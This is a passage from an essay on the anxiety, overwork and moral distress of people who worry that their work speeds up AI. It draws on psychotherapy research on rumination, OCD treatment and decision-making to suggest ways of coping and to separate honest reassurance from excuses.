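Overwork is probably the most common response, if trouble switching off is any guide. The psychotherapist's cases include a student who thinks constantly about AI safety and neglects everything else. When he burns out, he doesn't at first understand what has happened, and he becomes depressed because he can no longer work on the subject. Greenberg compares this to trying to win a long race by sprinting the whole way. Overwork may also speed up AI, because an engineer who feels guilty about building stronger models and tries to make up for it by being exceptionally diligent may build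 them faster.

Some people stay in their jobs and stop asking whether their work speeds up AI. In a resignation post quoted by Fortune (2026), Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". That phrase is a prediction, and later events can prove it wrong. Someone who decided in 2024 that no company would ever support slowing down had a fairly good case, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of four frontier companies had supported it. That person might still be right that the race will continue, but would need to look at the evidence again to find out.

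### Worry that improves a choice

Worry is useful when it raises a question whose answer could change what the person does. An engineer who wonders whether a new tool will go to customers or to the team that trains the next model can ask a manager, and request other work if it will go to the training team. Worrying about whether a 2021 paper helped bring about ChatGPT soon stops being useful, because the paper is already out and the engineer is unlikely to learn anything new after the first few hours of thinking about it.

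The psychologist Edward Watkins reviewed research on repeated thinking in 2008 and found that its effects depended partly on how concrete it was. People who think about a difficulty in abstract terms ("Why am I the sort of person who does this?") tend to solve problems less well and feel worse than people who think about particular events and next steps. Much of this research involved depressed people or short laboratory tasks, so we can't use it to decide how long an AI researcher should spend on a career decision. But it suggests that if an evening of worry has produced no new estimate, plan or question to ask someone, another evening probably won't either.

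The same check applies to reading the news. Greenberg points out that most updates about AI reveal no new danger and only revive the fear of an old one. He recommends choosing a few trusted sources and reading them at set times. He also suggests imagining a dial that controls how much fear one feels. Few people would leave it where it is or turn it to zero. Rodriguez had been drawn to the idea that great fear was the accurate response, but she decided that she would turn hers most of the way down.

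### What may help

Therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for a fear. The psychotherapist Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who have studied AI risk for years and still find it alarming. In one of Greenberg's cases, a woman becomes more anxious because her therapist treats her fear of AGI as irrational. However, the danger from AI is a separate question from one's own part in it, and someone may have researched the danger in depth without ever estimating their part.

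Therapists can address that second belief by asking the patient to list everyone and everything that contributed to a bad outcome, give each a slice of a pie chart, and draw their own slice last. For faster AI, the list would include chip makers, investors, customers, governments and thousands of other researchers. Using the earlier illustrative figures, an ordinary researcher's slice of frontier progress would be about 0.03%. The exercise is part of treatments that work well for OCD, but researchers have mostly tested those treatments as a whole, so it is unclear how much the exercise itself helps.

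Having only a small share of the risk won't comfort people who multiply that share by eight billion lives. But if they do this only for the harm they may cause, and not for the good they may do, they get a frightening number that can't help them make a decision.

Discussing the decision with other people can also help, and 80,000 Hours recommends doing so before taking a job at an AI company. In Greenberg's survey, people who had tried therapy, medication or talking with friends and family were especially likely to name these among the things that helped most. That is weak evidence, since nobody assigned them to a treatment or compared them with people who received none. In 2021, Georgina Morley and colleagues reviewed programs meant to relieve moral distress in health workers and found little strong evidence for any of them. For someone with scrupulosity, asking friends can make things worse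 if it has become part of the checking. It is better to ask one well-informed person once, write down the answer, and ask again only when the facts change.

Setting a date to stop deliberating has somewhat better support. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who were stuck on a decision to let a coin toss on his website help them settle it. For important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, people whose toss favored a change were more likely to make one, and they reported being happier six months later than people whose toss favored carrying on as before. This is evidence that people who can't decide tend to wait too long. Levitt measured only the happiness of the person choosing, so his study doesn't show whether a coin can pick the job that is better for the world.

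After making a decision, a person can set a date to review it and put off any doubts until then. In a small trial in 2013, Sarah Kate McGowan and Evelyn Behar asked chronic worriers to save their worrying for the same half hour each day. After two weeks, their worry and insomnia had fallen more than a comparison group's.

The evidence is much stronger for treating OCD and depression. In exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear without performing the ritual that relieves it. The anxious engineer would submit her code after one check, without asking anyone whether it was harmful. She would practice leaving the question unanswered and wouldn't have to believe that AI is safe. Edna Foa and colleagues tested this treatment in 2005 with 122 adults who had OCD. About 62% responded, compared with 42% who took the drug clomipramine and 8% who took a placebo. For depression, Pim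 Cuijpers and colleagues combined hundreds of trials in 2023 and found that 42% of patients responded to cognitive behavioral therapy, compared with 19% in control groups. None of these trials was about AI, but the treatments work for obsessions and low moods about many different subjects. Obsessive thoughts or rituals that take more than an hour a day are a common sign that a person should see a clinician. Greenberg would act earlier, when sleep or motivation begins to fail.

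Some respondents in his survey also said that starting concrete work on a problem had made them less anxious. This remedy is awkward for people who fear that the work itself does harm. It should suit them better if they choose work that can do little to speed up AI, such as helping to protect a model from theft.

### When reassurance becomes an excuse

One objection is that people who may be doing harm ought to feel bad, and that soothing them removes a reason to stop. Bengio used to tell himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find fixes in time. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped create modern AI, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. An employer also gains if counseling keeps a troubled engineer at work, which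 is a good reason to find a counselor the employer doesn't pay.

The objection is right that comfort can be dangerous, but it depends on distress making people more honest. Bengio's experience suggests the opposite, since a painful thought led him into motivated reasoning. Zarkesh thinks that people who see themselves as altruists find it especially hard to consider that their work may be harmful. Such people might reach an honest answer sooner if it were less painful.

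The content of the reassurance also matters. A person can check the claim "Your share of the acceleration is probably very small", believe it, and still quit their job. "Somebody else would have done it, so it doesn't matter" lets them decide without examining the job. Greenberg makes a similar distinction between acceptance and resignation, describing a patient with a probably fatal disease who accepts the odds and then does everything possible to improve them. Someone unsure which kind of comfort they have found can imagine hearing it from an engineer at the AI company they trust least. If it sounds like an excuse from that engineer, it is probably an excuse for them too.
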